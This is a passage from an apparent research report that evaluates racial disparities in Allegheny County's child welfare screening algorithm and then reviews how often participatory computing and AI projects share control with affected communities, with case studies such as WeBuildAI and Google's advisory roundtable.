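
This correction depends on the screener's experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than their senior colleagues did. If experienced staff leave, the county may lose some of the scepticism that narrowed the gap. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a period when a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and screeners were less likely to follow it in those cases.

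The Associated Press published the Carnegie Mellon findings in April 2022, along with the concerns of a family lawyer in Pittsburgh. A year later, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy organisation, and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group released an audit, *The Devil is in the Details*. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, the audit found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. The county's second evaluation had compared only Black and white children, so it could not have found the disparity for disabled residents.

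The auditors set out to examine the values in the tool's design, and the rules described above contain several. For example, the tool displays the highest score in a household, so one child's history can bring investigators to a home with four children. The designers could have used the average score, or the score of the child in the report. Accuracy alone does not settle that choice, because it also depends on how much intrusion on one child is acceptable for the sake of another.

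But to tell whether the tool made matters worse for Black families, we have to compare the higher rate found in the audit with what screeners did before they had a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues made that comparison using 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the county's investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool arrived.

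| Who decided | Gap between Black and white investigation rates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 10.9 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| The score alone, in a simulation | 20 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| Screeners with the tool | 9 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| Screeners with the tool | About 7.6 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |

The samples differ, and Rittenhouse's team counted reports, which can cover several children, but the figures are consistent. Screeners using the score produced a smaller gap than they had without it, and a smaller gap than the score would have produced alone.

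Adding a less equal score to the process made the result more equal, apparently because of how the highest-scoring reports were handled. Before the tool, screeners investigated Black children at a rate 6.4 points higher than white children whose reports had the same score and similar characteristics. The "High Risk Protocol" then made investigation the default for everyone at the top of the scale. Among the highest-scoring reports, the gap fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds, and stayed lower. Across all reports, the gap dropped sharply in the tool's first year and then partly widened again.

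The gap may have narrowed largely because the county investigated more white families, though Rittenhouse and colleagues call the evidence for this suggestive. The tool mainly raised investigation rates for families with the highest scores, and it seems to have added high-risk white families disproportionately. This is progress if the aim is to treat similar families alike, but anyone who regards an investigation as a harm in itself would conclude that more families were harmed.

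The study's wider claim, that both Black and white children were better off, depends on similar judgements. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a report as a missed case if the county did not investigate it and a child from that family entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. This measure assumes that courts remove children only when someone has mistreated them, which Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge may not always be true. Unnecessary investigations fell overall. Among the highest-scoring families, they rose when defined as investigations that no removal followed, but fell when defined as investigations in which the county confirmed no allegation.

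The gap in removals also narrowed, by 1.9 of 3.7 points. With abuse reports as a comparison group, the reduction was 1.7 points and only weakly significant. The department's summary of the Stanford evaluation is less cautious, describing a "striking alignment" between three studies that all found smaller racial gaps. But of the three reductions it lists from the Stanford work, only the one in case openings was statistically significant. The reductions in investigations and removals were not, even though the summary puts the one in removals at 100 percent.

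### Should the county score families at all?

Few residents knew enough about the tool to object to it. Lin, Schwanke and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,566 people in spring 2021 for *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*, and only 8 percent had heard of any algorithm that local government used for public decisions. Thirty-seven percent approved of algorithms in social services, compared with 71 percent in transport. Non-white respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to disapprove strongly across the sectors in the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population, but they recruited from a registry of volunteers, and only a fifth of those invited replied.

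Workshops give people more time to form a view. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops for *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019) with families and professionals who had experience of child welfare in the United States and New Zealand. The project aimed to explore guidelines for trusted use, according to its page on the Centre for Social Data Analytics' site, *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who built the Allegheny tool, were among the paper's five authors.

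*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes those earlier workshops, in which Brown's team partnered with a child welfare agency and asked participants about scenarios involving particular design choices. The participants' distrust of the existing system made them uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions, and the researchers recommended greater transparency and better communication. These changes might help people who misunderstand the tool, but they would do much less for people who understand it and distrust the agency that uses it.

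Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of any agency and asked whether predictive models should be used at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Most were parents whom child welfare agencies had investigated, people who worked in the system, or both. Of the 32 who answered a survey question on whether current models would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. One participant trusted child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and 26 did not.

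Alexandra Chouldechova co-wrote both papers, so the contrast is not simply between researchers who favour such tools and researchers who oppose them. The later workshops allowed answers that the earlier ones had little room for:

- Agencies' records could be used to evaluate the agencies. One participant, a former foster youth who now runs a private agency, argued that six open cases on a family show six occasions when the system failed to help.
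- Software could advise teachers and others who must report suspected neglect when not to report, and where to send a family for help instead.
- Models could direct money and services to families, though some participants feared that this would bring more families under surveillance.
- Agencies could spend the money on better pay, smaller caseloads or direct payments to parents.

Some workers wanted more radical change than some parents did. In one workshop, all four participants were child welfare workers and agreed that abolishing the system would be best, while several highly critical parents wanted it reduced and reformed. Two people wanted to abolish the system but keep the predictive tools.

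Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models. Their evidence is too limited to support that conclusion on its own, because the participants were volunteers, recruited largely through professional contacts and an organisation for affected parents, and most lived in New York or California. But the workshops do show which objections accuracy evaluations will miss.

One of those objections concerns poverty. Stapleton and colleagues write that some models use public benefits records along with criminal and public health data, and they cite the Allegheny tool's early documentation as an example. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues later changed the records the model used and the outcome it predicted, as they report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Virginia Eubanks had criticised the tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book about how digital systems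 treat poor people, and the county published a reply. The problem extends beyond benefits data, because any model that relies on public records has more information about families who use public services. For example, the county's database may have no record of a parent's drug treatment at a private clinic, but it does record treatment through a county programme.

There is still a reasonable case for using such records, because leaving out poverty might make the model miss children in danger. Poverty is strongly associated with child maltreatment, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that it is a cause. The department's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) estimates that hardship from federal cuts to Medicaid and food assistance could raise neglect reports by 20 to 30 percent within a year.

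But if poverty causes neglect, a record of poverty is also a reason to send money. One parent in the workshops described going on welfare to survive after a partner left, and being stigmatised for it. Whether poverty records should count as risk depends largely on what happens after a high score. Sending an investigator requires a different level of proof from offering help with the rent, and a study that measures only the accuracy of the prediction doesn't account for that difference.

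### The tool in 2026

At the end of October 2026, the department still described the tool on its website as in use. Its director, Erin Dalton, left in March to run New York City's Department of Social Services, and the county named Alex Jutca as her permanent replacement in September (WPXI's *New Allegheny County Department of Human Services director named* (2026)). Oregon dropped its own tool, which Allegheny's had inspired, in 2022 (PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*), and California abandoned plans for a similar one.

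Much of what researchers know about the Allegheny tool is now out of date. The county revised the model in November 2018 and January 2019 and had a third version in place by July 2019. The data in Rittenhouse and colleagues' 2026 paper end in September 2019, and those in the second Stanford evaluation end in March 2021.

The consequences of a report have also changed since 2023, when the county began offering some services, such as transport and help at home, during an investigation without first opening a case. The county says 1,759 families received this help in the 2024–25 financial year and 78 percent of them avoided a case. There is no comparison group, so the figures don't show how many would have avoided one anyway.

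The county has also expanded Hello Baby, a voluntary programme that offers support to families of young children at the highest predicted risk. It had 3,166 active families in 2025. The programme resembles the workshop participants' idea of using prediction to direct help. It also raises their worry about that idea, because the help comes from the department that could later investigate the families.

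### What shared control would have added

All of these studies, including both sets of workshops, were researcher-led because the affected families had no control over the research. Stapleton and colleagues involved parents more than most. They consulted affected parents when designing the study, and leaders of a parents' organisation helped to run the two parent-only sessions. But the researchers chose the main questions, sorted the transcripts into themes and published the themes they thought most relevant to a computing conference. One parent asked the lead author whether the work would benefit families or just his career.

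They acknowledge that working without an agency partner let them ask whether the tools should exist, but left agencies with no reason to listen to them. Brown's team asked narrower questions, but had a partner that could act on its findings.

If parents in Allegheny County had shared control of the research, they might have begun with families who were investigated but kept their children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, the county investigated about 35,400 neglect reports, and 9 percent led to a removal within three months. In the other 32,000 or so investigations, the children stayed at home, at least for those months. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that they "do not know the costs and benefits of investigation", yet their claim that children are better off rests on a judgement about both. Families could have described the working days they lost, how their children reacted to a stranger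 searching the kitchen, and whether they stopped asking schools or clinics for help for fear of being reported again. One mother in Stapleton's workshops had called a domestic violence hotline and ended up being investigated and having her child removed.

Families could also have checked the county's records for errors, such as a jail record that belongs to someone else or an old allegation from an angry former partner. They could have helped decide what counts as an improvement before anyone reported that the racial gap had narrowed. Some might have welcomed a smaller gap however it came about, while others might have wanted the study to report first whether the county was investigating fewer Black families.

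None of this would have replaced the evaluations, which needed the county's records to measure the racial gap. Parents under investigation also have interests that sometimes differ from their children's. Adults who grew up in foster care may think the county should have stepped in sooner, or should never have taken them from home. Stapleton and colleagues recruited few of these adults and list this as a limitation, which a partnership made up only of parents would share.

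## How often does computing research that calls itself participatory share control?

Parents in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops could say what they thought of child welfare scoring, but they had no control over the research. To find out how typical this is, several teams have counted who decided what in published computing projects labeled participatory or community-based. Even in projects that worked closely with a community, participants often helped gather the data but rarely helped interpret them. Most of these projects built new technology, so the counts are less informative about research on systems already in use.

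### Projects that built technology with communities

Cooper and colleagues made the most detailed count. They searched five databases for peer-reviewed papers in English, published between January 2000 and July 2021, using terms such as "community-based" and "participatory action research". Of the 1,397 texts they found, they kept only those that described developing a piece of technology and in which community members had taken part in the research. That left 47 papers, on projects ranging from phone apps to air-quality monitors. Two of the researchers read each paper in full.

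| What the community did | Projects, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Identified the problem | 14 (30%) |
| Shared control over planning the research activities and collecting data | 33 (70%) |
| Shared control over building the technology | 27 (57%) |
| Shared control over analysing the data | 4 (8%) |
| Helped to present the results to others | 18 (38%) |

So at most four of the 47 projects could have shared control at every stage. In 33 projects, researchers identified the problem from their own knowledge, usually with some input from the community. The community joined 21 of these while the researchers were still planning the activities, and the other 12 only when the activities began.

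Most projects produced something for the community. Twenty-nine reported outputs for both the community and the researchers, and another 11 reported an output for the community but only a publication for the researchers. In the remaining seven, only the researchers got an output, often a set of design principles that other designers could use but the community could not.

A paper's label is somewhat informative. Of the 20 papers that described their approach as community-based, 11 covered projects that lasted a year or more, compared with only about six of the 27 that used a term such as "participatory design" or "action research". A long project doesn't necessarily share control, but one that ends within a few months gives a community little time to change the project's direction.

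These percentages probably overstate how often computing researchers share control, because Cooper and colleagues had excluded research that was only about a community or located in one. The projects also involved intended users more often than other people affected. Forty-four of the 47 involved people who would use or maintain the technology, and only nine involved anyone who would not.

More important for this report, Cooper and colleagues also left out papers that used community-based methods only to evaluate the impact of an existing technology. Their review included a paper on a canoe designed with visually impaired paddlers, but it would have excluded an audit of the county's score by the applicants it flags, unless those applicants were also building something.

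The review therefore offers little direct guidance on impact research, where the pattern could well differ. People already harmed by a system often know what problem they want to study, so they might choose the question more often than the 30 percent in Cooper's count. Researchers could find it harder to share control of the analysis when it depends on confidential records.

### Participatory AI

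Participants appear to have had less influence in projects that built AI systems. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues searched computing and AI conference papers for projects that used participatory techniques to design an AI system. They found 80, coded how much say participants had in each, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects.

All 80 projects asked participants about the user interface, such as how the system should explain its results. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose. Eight allowed input into the model, including which information it used, what it aimed to optimise and where to set the threshold for a decision. In the county, those choices would be what counts as a sign of fraud and how high a score must be before a file goes to an investigator.

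Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, while only six relied on relationships with community groups to help decide who should take part. Three involved community members throughout. Contact was usually brief, and researchers met the same participants more than once in fewer than a quarter of the projects. One interviewee said that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because token participation can harm participants or displace more meaningful participation.

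Delgado and colleagues describe projects that used stand-ins for the people affected, such as teachers in place of children, or actors trained to play patients. Other projects trained a model on people's stated preferences and used it to vote on their behalf. One researcher who tried this found that participants' priorities changed while the team was still collecting them.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI, but Delgado's team looked only for papers about designing AI systems. If a tenants' association had persuaded the county to scrap its score in the first month, there would have been no design to write about and probably no paper in the sample. The finding shows that participants in AI design projects do not get this choice, but not how often communities elsewhere have refused a system.

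Corbett and colleagues (2023) reached a similar judgement using a different measure, Arnstein's ladder. They found that most of the recent work on participatory AI informs or consults people, as Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Participatory AI*.

The label "participatory design" has also become a loose one. Qi and Yu (2025), in *Participatory Design in Human-Computer Interaction*, examined 185 projects from conferences held between 2014 and 2024 whose authors said they had used it. They looked for four features that the older literature treats as central:

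- cooperation between users and designers;
- a political commitment to giving users a say in decisions and improving their situation;
- learning in both directions;
- inventing new designs together.

Qi and Yu had come across work labelled as participatory design in which participants only tested the product and made no design decisions. They chose representative papers and did not search exhaustively, so their sample is better evidence of how varied the practice is than of how often it goes wrong. They write that participatory design served three purposes in these projects, which were exploring possible designs, developing solutions, and refining participatory design itself, but they do not list a community's own reasons for taking part.

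### Who starts the project, and who joins it

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied how 37 AI projects found their participants. Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects and participants in only five. Four had no clear line between the two groups, and in the rest it was at least partly unclear who had started it. Most projects recruited through organisations, as Cooper and Zafiroglu's participation brokers did.

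Kim and colleagues also recorded each group's role. Twenty-four projects involved people who would use the system to make decisions, and 23 involved people who supplied or labelled data. Only 14 involved the people the decisions would be about, which is the role flagged applicants have in the county.

Kim's results are more favourable than Delgado's on one measure. Kim's team used Delgado's scale of participation. At its highest level, owning the process, participants help decide how the project runs as well as what it produces. The team placed ten of the 37 projects at that level for at least some participants. The difference probably comes from the choice of projects. Kim and colleagues deliberately sought variety and included projects that did not call themselves participatory, so the proportion is not an estimate of how common such ownership is.

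The newest count, Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It is a public atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, drawn partly from 95 that Magana Arango and Shilton had analysed in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*. Of the 131, 39 were community-led, 26 were co-design projects, 22 gave participants a role in governance, and only six were public consultations. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects (65 percent), more than twice the share of Cooper's projects in which the community identified the problem.

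This does not show rapid progress since 2021, partly because Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed some way for affected people or front-line workers to influence decisions. That rule excludes many of the weak projects that dominate Delgado's sample. Taking part in formulating a problem is also an easier test to meet than identifying it. Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census and marks 61 of its 131 entries for caution or further review. Some borderline cases come from city registers of algorithms, where the evidence of participation is a documented oversight arrangement.

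The counts are closer on how often participants help build the model. Nine projects in Mushkani's atlas involved participants in model development, and 16 involved them in training. So even among projects that could show real influence, few included participants in building the model, which is similar to what Delgado found.

### Research on the effects of AI

None of these reviews measures how often research on AI's impacts shares control with the people affected. Two studies from 2022 come closer to the subject but measure related things instead.

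In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) examined how far 526 papers dealt with real applications and with the people whom AI harms most. The papers came from the two leading conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 to 2021. Just over half, 52 percent, were about concrete uses or particular groups of people, and the rest treated ethics in the abstract. Forty percent did not mention unequal effects on any group, and another 31 percent mentioned them only in passing. The share that did not mention unequal effects fell from 61 percent in 2018 to 29 percent in 2021.

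This measures attention to affected people, which researchers can give without sharing control. But researchers are very unlikely to have shared control with people their papers never mention. Birhane's team read only the abstract, introduction and closing sections of each paper, so they may have missed some collaborations described in the methods sections.

Their example is COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Many of the conference papers cited an analysis of the score's racial disparities by the news organisation ProPublica, or used its data. Most of those papers tried to make such predictions fairer, and few examined how the data came about or whether better predictions would help the defendants. People with a criminal record might have raised both questions if they had helped to choose the topic.

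For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people involved in auditing algorithms. They received 152 replies, 56 from people who had personally worked on an audit. Forty-six auditors answered a question about involving those most at risk of harm. Nineteen (41 percent) called such involvement critical, but only two (4 percent) supplied a link to an audit method that showed it.

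Secrecy may explain much of the gap between 41 and 4 percent. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only seven gave any documentation, and several said that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing it. Some may have interviewed affected people and been unable to prove it. But involving people can mean no more than interviewing them, so even the 41 percent figure doesn't measure how many shared control. An internal auditor at a social media company had watched many workshops with sticky notes and had "never seen any of that translate into model and into code".

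The survey also focused on professional auditors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically include people who carry out community-based or participatory audits, the group most likely to share control. Mushkani's atlas includes such audits but lists only six, which is too few to show what participatory audits are usually like, and Mushkani's search may have missed others.

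### What published papers leave out

All the reviews of papers depend on what researchers wrote about their own projects. Cooper and colleagues note that their figures show what papers reported, and that a project may have done more. A team might have interpreted interviews together with residents, then cut the description to meet a page limit. Researchers also sometimes publish their early work with a community separately, so the later paper appears to begin with a problem they chose alone. Twenty of the 37 projects in Kim's review did not even explain how they had recruited at least one group of participants.

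Some papers probably err the other way and overstate how much control communities had, because researchers have an interest in describing their partnerships favourably. A paper might call control "shared" when residents had approved a plan they felt unable to refuse. Reviewers cannot check this from the text, and very few of the papers give the community's own account. Cooper and colleagues found only a few projects with community partners as co-authors.

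Cooper and colleagues included only papers from peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings, because they wanted to study what academic computing rewards. This leaves out most work that communities publish themselves, although they recognise that publications outside these venues are central to community-based research. A tenants' group's leaflet about its study of a landlord's screening software would not be among the 47 papers, even if the group's members had controlled every stage of the research. The counts can therefore show how academics share control when they write for other academics, but not how much research communities lead.

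Mushkani searched more widely, including project websites and public registers, but mainly in English and German. Half of the projects in the atlas are in North America or Europe, which Mushkani attributes partly to the limits of the search. The 131 entries rely on pages from 107 web domains, many belonging to small organisations. When one of these organisations closes or redesigns its site, the only public record of who made the decisions may disappear.

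## What forms can a collaboration take?

Projects that these reviews count as participatory may have little else in common. In one, a company pays outside experts to comment on its products. In another, residents choose the question, collect the data and ask a statistician to check their work. The table lists five forms of collaboration, from least to most community control.

| Form | Who has the final say | What the community can stop |
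|---|---|---|
| Standing advisory group | The company or agency that asks for advice | Nothing, though members can resign |
| Participants write the decision rule | The organisation that uses the rule | Nothing outright, though they affect every result |
| Long-term partnership around a shared data task | The partners, by agreement | Its own part in the work, and whatever else the partners have agreed |
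| Jointly directed research body | Community and academic directors together | New projects as well as current ones |
| Community-led research | The affected people | Anything, including the academics' involvement |

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues treat the amount of power participants have separately from what is "on the table", because having the final say matters little when there is not much left to decide. An advisory group may be free to discuss whether a product should exist but have no power to stop it. People who write a decision rule may affect thousands of results, but only on a question someone else has set.

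### Advising a company

Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable is a group of outside experts in subjects such as education, law, criminal justice and economic development, who advise the company on how its AI products could harm people. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's first four years, from 2019. Nine of the paper's 17 authors worked at Google, and the rest came from universities, policy groups and non-profits.

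A typical session on a product has four steps:

1. A product team asks the Google staff who organise the roundtable for help, for instance in deciding which harms to deal with first.
2. The organisers help the team to prepare a presentation and questions. The team explains how the product works and which failures it has already found.
3. The members discuss the product with the team, point out further harms and suggest remedies.
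4. The organisers share notes and may hold follow-up meetings. Sometimes they develop sets of test inputs designed to make the model fail.

Google pays the roundtable's members for their time. They cannot veto a product, and the roundtable is not a formal part of the company's AI governance process, although that process does send some product teams to it.

Advice can still change the question a team is asking. Some teams at Google wanted to measure whether products worked equally well for different social groups, and asked the roundtable to endorse ways of estimating users' demographic characteristics. The members were more concerned about whether people had good reason to trust a large technology company with such data, given how others had misused similar data. More accurate estimates would not have addressed that concern. Smith-Loud and colleagues do not report what the teams did next.

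They are similarly vague about the roundtable's other results. They list changes that teams may make after a session, such as using more diverse data or dropping a harmful use, but not how often any team did so. The evidence is the organisers' and members' reflections on their own meetings. The product teams probably learned something, since few engineers will have studied redlining, the practice of denying loans or services to certain neighbourhoods, often because of race, but there is no evidence about whether the products became less harmful.

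The emphasis on expertise also limits who can take part. The organisers looked for people skilled in evidence-based analysis, so most members study or represent affected groups. An applicant whom the county's fraud score had flagged three times would probably not have qualified. The agenda has also narrowed, from an exchange of research, with first-year sessions on human rights and racial equity in big data, to feedback on particular products. Smith-Loud and colleagues say that everyone involved wanted this change. It brings members closer to real decisions, but a product team now usually chooses the subject, and by then it may have a product it wants to launch. The organisers would prefer to hold these conversations while teams are still deciding which problem to solve, when advice that members cannot enforce is most likely to have an effect.

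Smith-Loud and colleagues hope that members will trust the company more when they see it use their advice, and perhaps pass that trust on to their communities. This is reasonable if the company acts on the advice, but otherwise the members will have lent their reputations to products they could not change.

Academics can ignore advice as easily as companies can. A participant in a workshop described by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues spent many unpaid hours reviewing a research paper about sex workers, explaining how it could cause harm and suggesting changes. The researchers published the paper without making any of the changes, and the reviewer had no way to object.

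### Writing the decision rule

Another way to make sure that an organisation uses people's views is to build them into its software. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit, drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff dispatchers chose where each donation went, and on a busy day one dispatcher handled more than 100. As a result, 20 percent of the receiving organisations got 70 percent of the donations. The staff wanted software to recommend recipients, but were unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

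Together with the non-profit, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), asked 23 participants to settle the balance. They were donors, volunteers, workers at receiving organisations, and the staff who oversaw the matching. The process took a year:

1. **Choosing the factors.** These came from an earlier study of what people involved in the service thought was fair, by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. Lizarondo worked at 412 Food Rescue. The researchers kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. There were eight, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation.
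2. **Comparing pairs.** Each participant saw two imaginary organisations and chose which should get a donation. They did this 40 to 50 times, and software worked out a model of their choices.
3. **Writing rules by hand.** Participants who wanted to could also give points to each factor themselves, then test the result on a few more pairs.
4. **Choosing a model.** The 15 participants who reached this stage saw their two models side by side, with the cases where the models disagreed. Ten chose the model the software had learned, and five chose their own rules.
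5. **Voting.** For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

The learned model multiplies each factor by a weight for how much the person cares about it, then adds up the results to give each organisation a score. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model treats a person's opinion of an organisation as varying around this score in a bell curve. The person will nearly always pick the organisation with the higher score if the gap is large, but could pick either if it is small. The software chooses the weights that best explain the person's actual choices.

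The system combines the models' rankings by Borda count, which gives points for position. With three options, each model's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Suppose there are only two factors, nearness and need, each scored from 0 to 10. A shelter scores 9 for nearness and 1 for need, a food pantry scores 6 and 5, and an after-school club scores 2 and 7. A volunteer gives nearness a weight of 0.8 and need 0.2, a dispatcher weights them equally, and a charity worker gives nearness 0.2 and need 0.8. The volunteer's model gives the shelter 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4.

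| Voter's model | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 7.4 (2 points) | 5.8 (1 point) | 3.0 (0 points) |
| Dispatcher | 5.0 (1 point) | 5.5 (2 points) | 4.5 (0 points) |
| Charity worker | 2.6 (0 points) | 5.2 (1 point) | 6.0 (2 points) |
| **Total points** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

Each voter has a different first choice, and the pantry wins because the other two voters both rank it second. The result also depends on how much each ballot counts. If the volunteer's ballot counted three times, the shelter would win with 7 points to the pantry's 6.

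In the real project, the participants suggested giving, on average, 46 percent of the votes to the staff of 412 Food Rescue, 24 percent to the receiving organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes in 100, compared with 3 for each person from a receiving organisation. Most participants thought the staff should have the most influence because they ran the service and knew it best.

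Lee and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 5 percent of the total under the dispatchers and about 20 percent under the algorithm. The algorithm also sent more of the food to poorer areas and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. But the team compared it only with the dispatchers and with random choice, which spread the donations even more evenly. Any consistent rule might have done better than tired dispatchers, so the test cannot show how much the participants' views contributed. At the time of the paper, 412 Food Rescue had not yet started using the algorithm.

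The models reproduced people's views imperfectly. When 14 participants judged 50 new pairs, their learned models predicted between 56 and 94 percent of the answers, where guessing would get about half right. The volunteer whose model scored lowest had also written rules by hand, which predicted 80 percent. Another eight participants left before checking their models, but their early models still counted in the vote. The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member gave more weight to travel time when comparing pairs, and more to poverty and income when writing rules. She chose the model based on the pairs because it seemed closer to how the work had to be done.

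Taking part had some benefits that did not depend on the algorithm. Staff discovered that they disagreed about whether larger or mid-sized organisations should come first, and one realised that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed. Most participants came to trust the organisation more, but one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and food access, the factors that mattered most to her.

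The clients who eat the donated food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally know little about how the donations reach them, and that 412 Food Rescue did not have their contact details. Workers at the receiving organisations represented them. Participants volunteered in response to an email from the staff, and all but one were white. The team planned to include clients and recruit more people from minority groups in its next version.

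Research grants, including some from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, supported the work, and participants earned $10 an hour. They could not veto the algorithm or prevent 412 Food Rescue from changing it. Dispatchers could overrule any recommendation, and almost all the participants approved of this because a dispatcher might have information that the software lacked.

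The method suits decisions that come up often and depend on a few factors people can easily understand. Lee and colleagues think algorithms with hundreds of factors would need new techniques, and that a closed process is good enough where everyone already accepts a single measure of success.

### When every option is wrong

An algorithm that combines people's preferences can only choose among the options it has. Robertson and Salehi (2020) raise this objection to the general approach in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, citing Lee's project as one example. They examine the system San Francisco introduced in 2011 to assign children to schools. Families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm tried to satisfy their rankings as far as possible. The school district hoped this would make classrooms more diverse, but Robertson and Salehi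 write that it made segregation worse, and that in 2018 the district's board voted to redesign the system.

The system assumed that families already had settled preferences. Parents told Robertson and Salehi that researching schools was slow and frustrating, and many relied on other parents for information. White, better-off parents said their friends strongly preferred a few schools, often ones with more white and better-off pupils.

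It also assumed that a ranking could express everything a family needed. A parent without a car may be unable to choose an excellent school that has no school bus. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, which families could not request by ranking existing schools. Satisfying everyone's preferences also does not necessarily produce a good result overall. Even if every child had got their first choice, San Francisco's schools would still have been heavily segregated.

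The objection is more serious for a fraud score than for a food delivery. Suppose the county asks applicants to rank 60, 75 and 90 as thresholds for sending a file to an investigator. An applicant who wants the county to scrap the score still has to give two points to one of the thresholds. The county could add "no score" to the ballot, but whoever writes the ballot would still have a good deal of power. Suppose three of five applicants prefer "no score" to a threshold of 75, and the other two prefer the threshold. If those are the only options, "no score" wins by 3 points to 2. The county then adds a threshold of 80, which all five like less than 75, though the two who favour a threshold still prefer it to "no score". Now "no score" gets 6 points, 75 gets 7 and 80 gets 2, so the county keeps the score even though no applicant has changed their mind.

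Lee's project avoids some of these problems. Its participants weighted the factors, which let them influence the rule and not just its results. Robertson and Salehi recommend this approach and use Lee's project as their example. They also accept that combining preferences can help build trust among people with roughly equal power and resources. The food rescue participants largely agreed on their aims, too. Every group's average model had distance among its top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need. But 412 Food Rescue had already decided it wanted an algorithm, so the project did not test whether participants could reject one.

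Robertson and Salehi would add public discussion, so that people can learn about one another's needs and help decide which options are available. They think such discussion needs good technical tools. In 2014, Stanford doctoral candidate Matt Kasman used simulations to show San Francisco officials that giving local children priority over those from underserved neighbourhoods would make access less equal. The officials rejected the proposal. Robertson and Salehi also want families to be able to direct such analyses. They warn that many parents have no time left after researching schools, so organisers would need to keep meetings short and help with transport and childcare. Lee and colleagues agree that an open forum might be necessary where opinions are sharply divided, though their own project did not test such a situation.

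### Sharing a data task

A long-term partnership can give participants more to decide than a vote on a fixed list does. The partners may design something together, as in the project behind Seattle's Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, or work together on a data task. *Community-driven data science practices* (Barreda, Diaz Eaton and colleagues, 2026) describes two data partnerships between mathematicians and local people. Neither studied an automated decision system, but both involved the kinds of records that a study of one might use.

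One collaboration began in Williamstown, Massachusetts, a town of about 7,500 people. In August 2020 a police officer sued the town, alleging racism and sexual harassment in the police department. Residents formed a reform group, and its data team requested the department's records. The department could provide them only as thousands of printed pages. Residents, students at the local college and scholars from elsewhere scanned the pages and spent a weekend getting the data into a barely usable state. Turning the scans into structured text took much of the first year.

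The researchers met the organisers to find out what residents wanted to know. People asked whether officers wrote more tickets on the third shift, and whether they stopped more drivers in White Oaks, a mainly Black neighbourhood. The researchers realised they needed local knowledge to answer such questions. Barreda and colleagues describe the method and software in detail but do not report the answers.

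The researchers formed the Small Town Policing Accountability Lab to help other places do the same. About three-quarters of US towns and cities have fewer than 5,000 people, but most large studies of police data focus on big cities or whole states. The lab's draft toolkit explains how to form a team, obtain and clean records, map them against census data, analyse them and use the results to press for change. It recommends that every team include a data analyst and at least one person who lives or works in the area the police cover. An organiser, a lawyer or social scientist, and someone good at presenting data are useful additions.

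Local people are especially valuable when the team is preparing the data, because police records often lack explanations. Published data may also contain changes that are easy to miss. In Minneapolis, for example, the published data obscure exactly where incidents happened, so someone looking at individual incidents could unknowingly match them to the wrong census area. Residents of Durham, North Carolina, and Rochester, New York, have used the lab's work in their own communities.

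Residents have no formal veto in this model. Police records are generally public, so a town cannot stop outsiders from analysing them, and one local person on a team of five could easily lose an argument. Residents have influence because they know things the researchers need to know. The lab also makes its software freely available, so residents with enough technical skill can do the analysis themselves.

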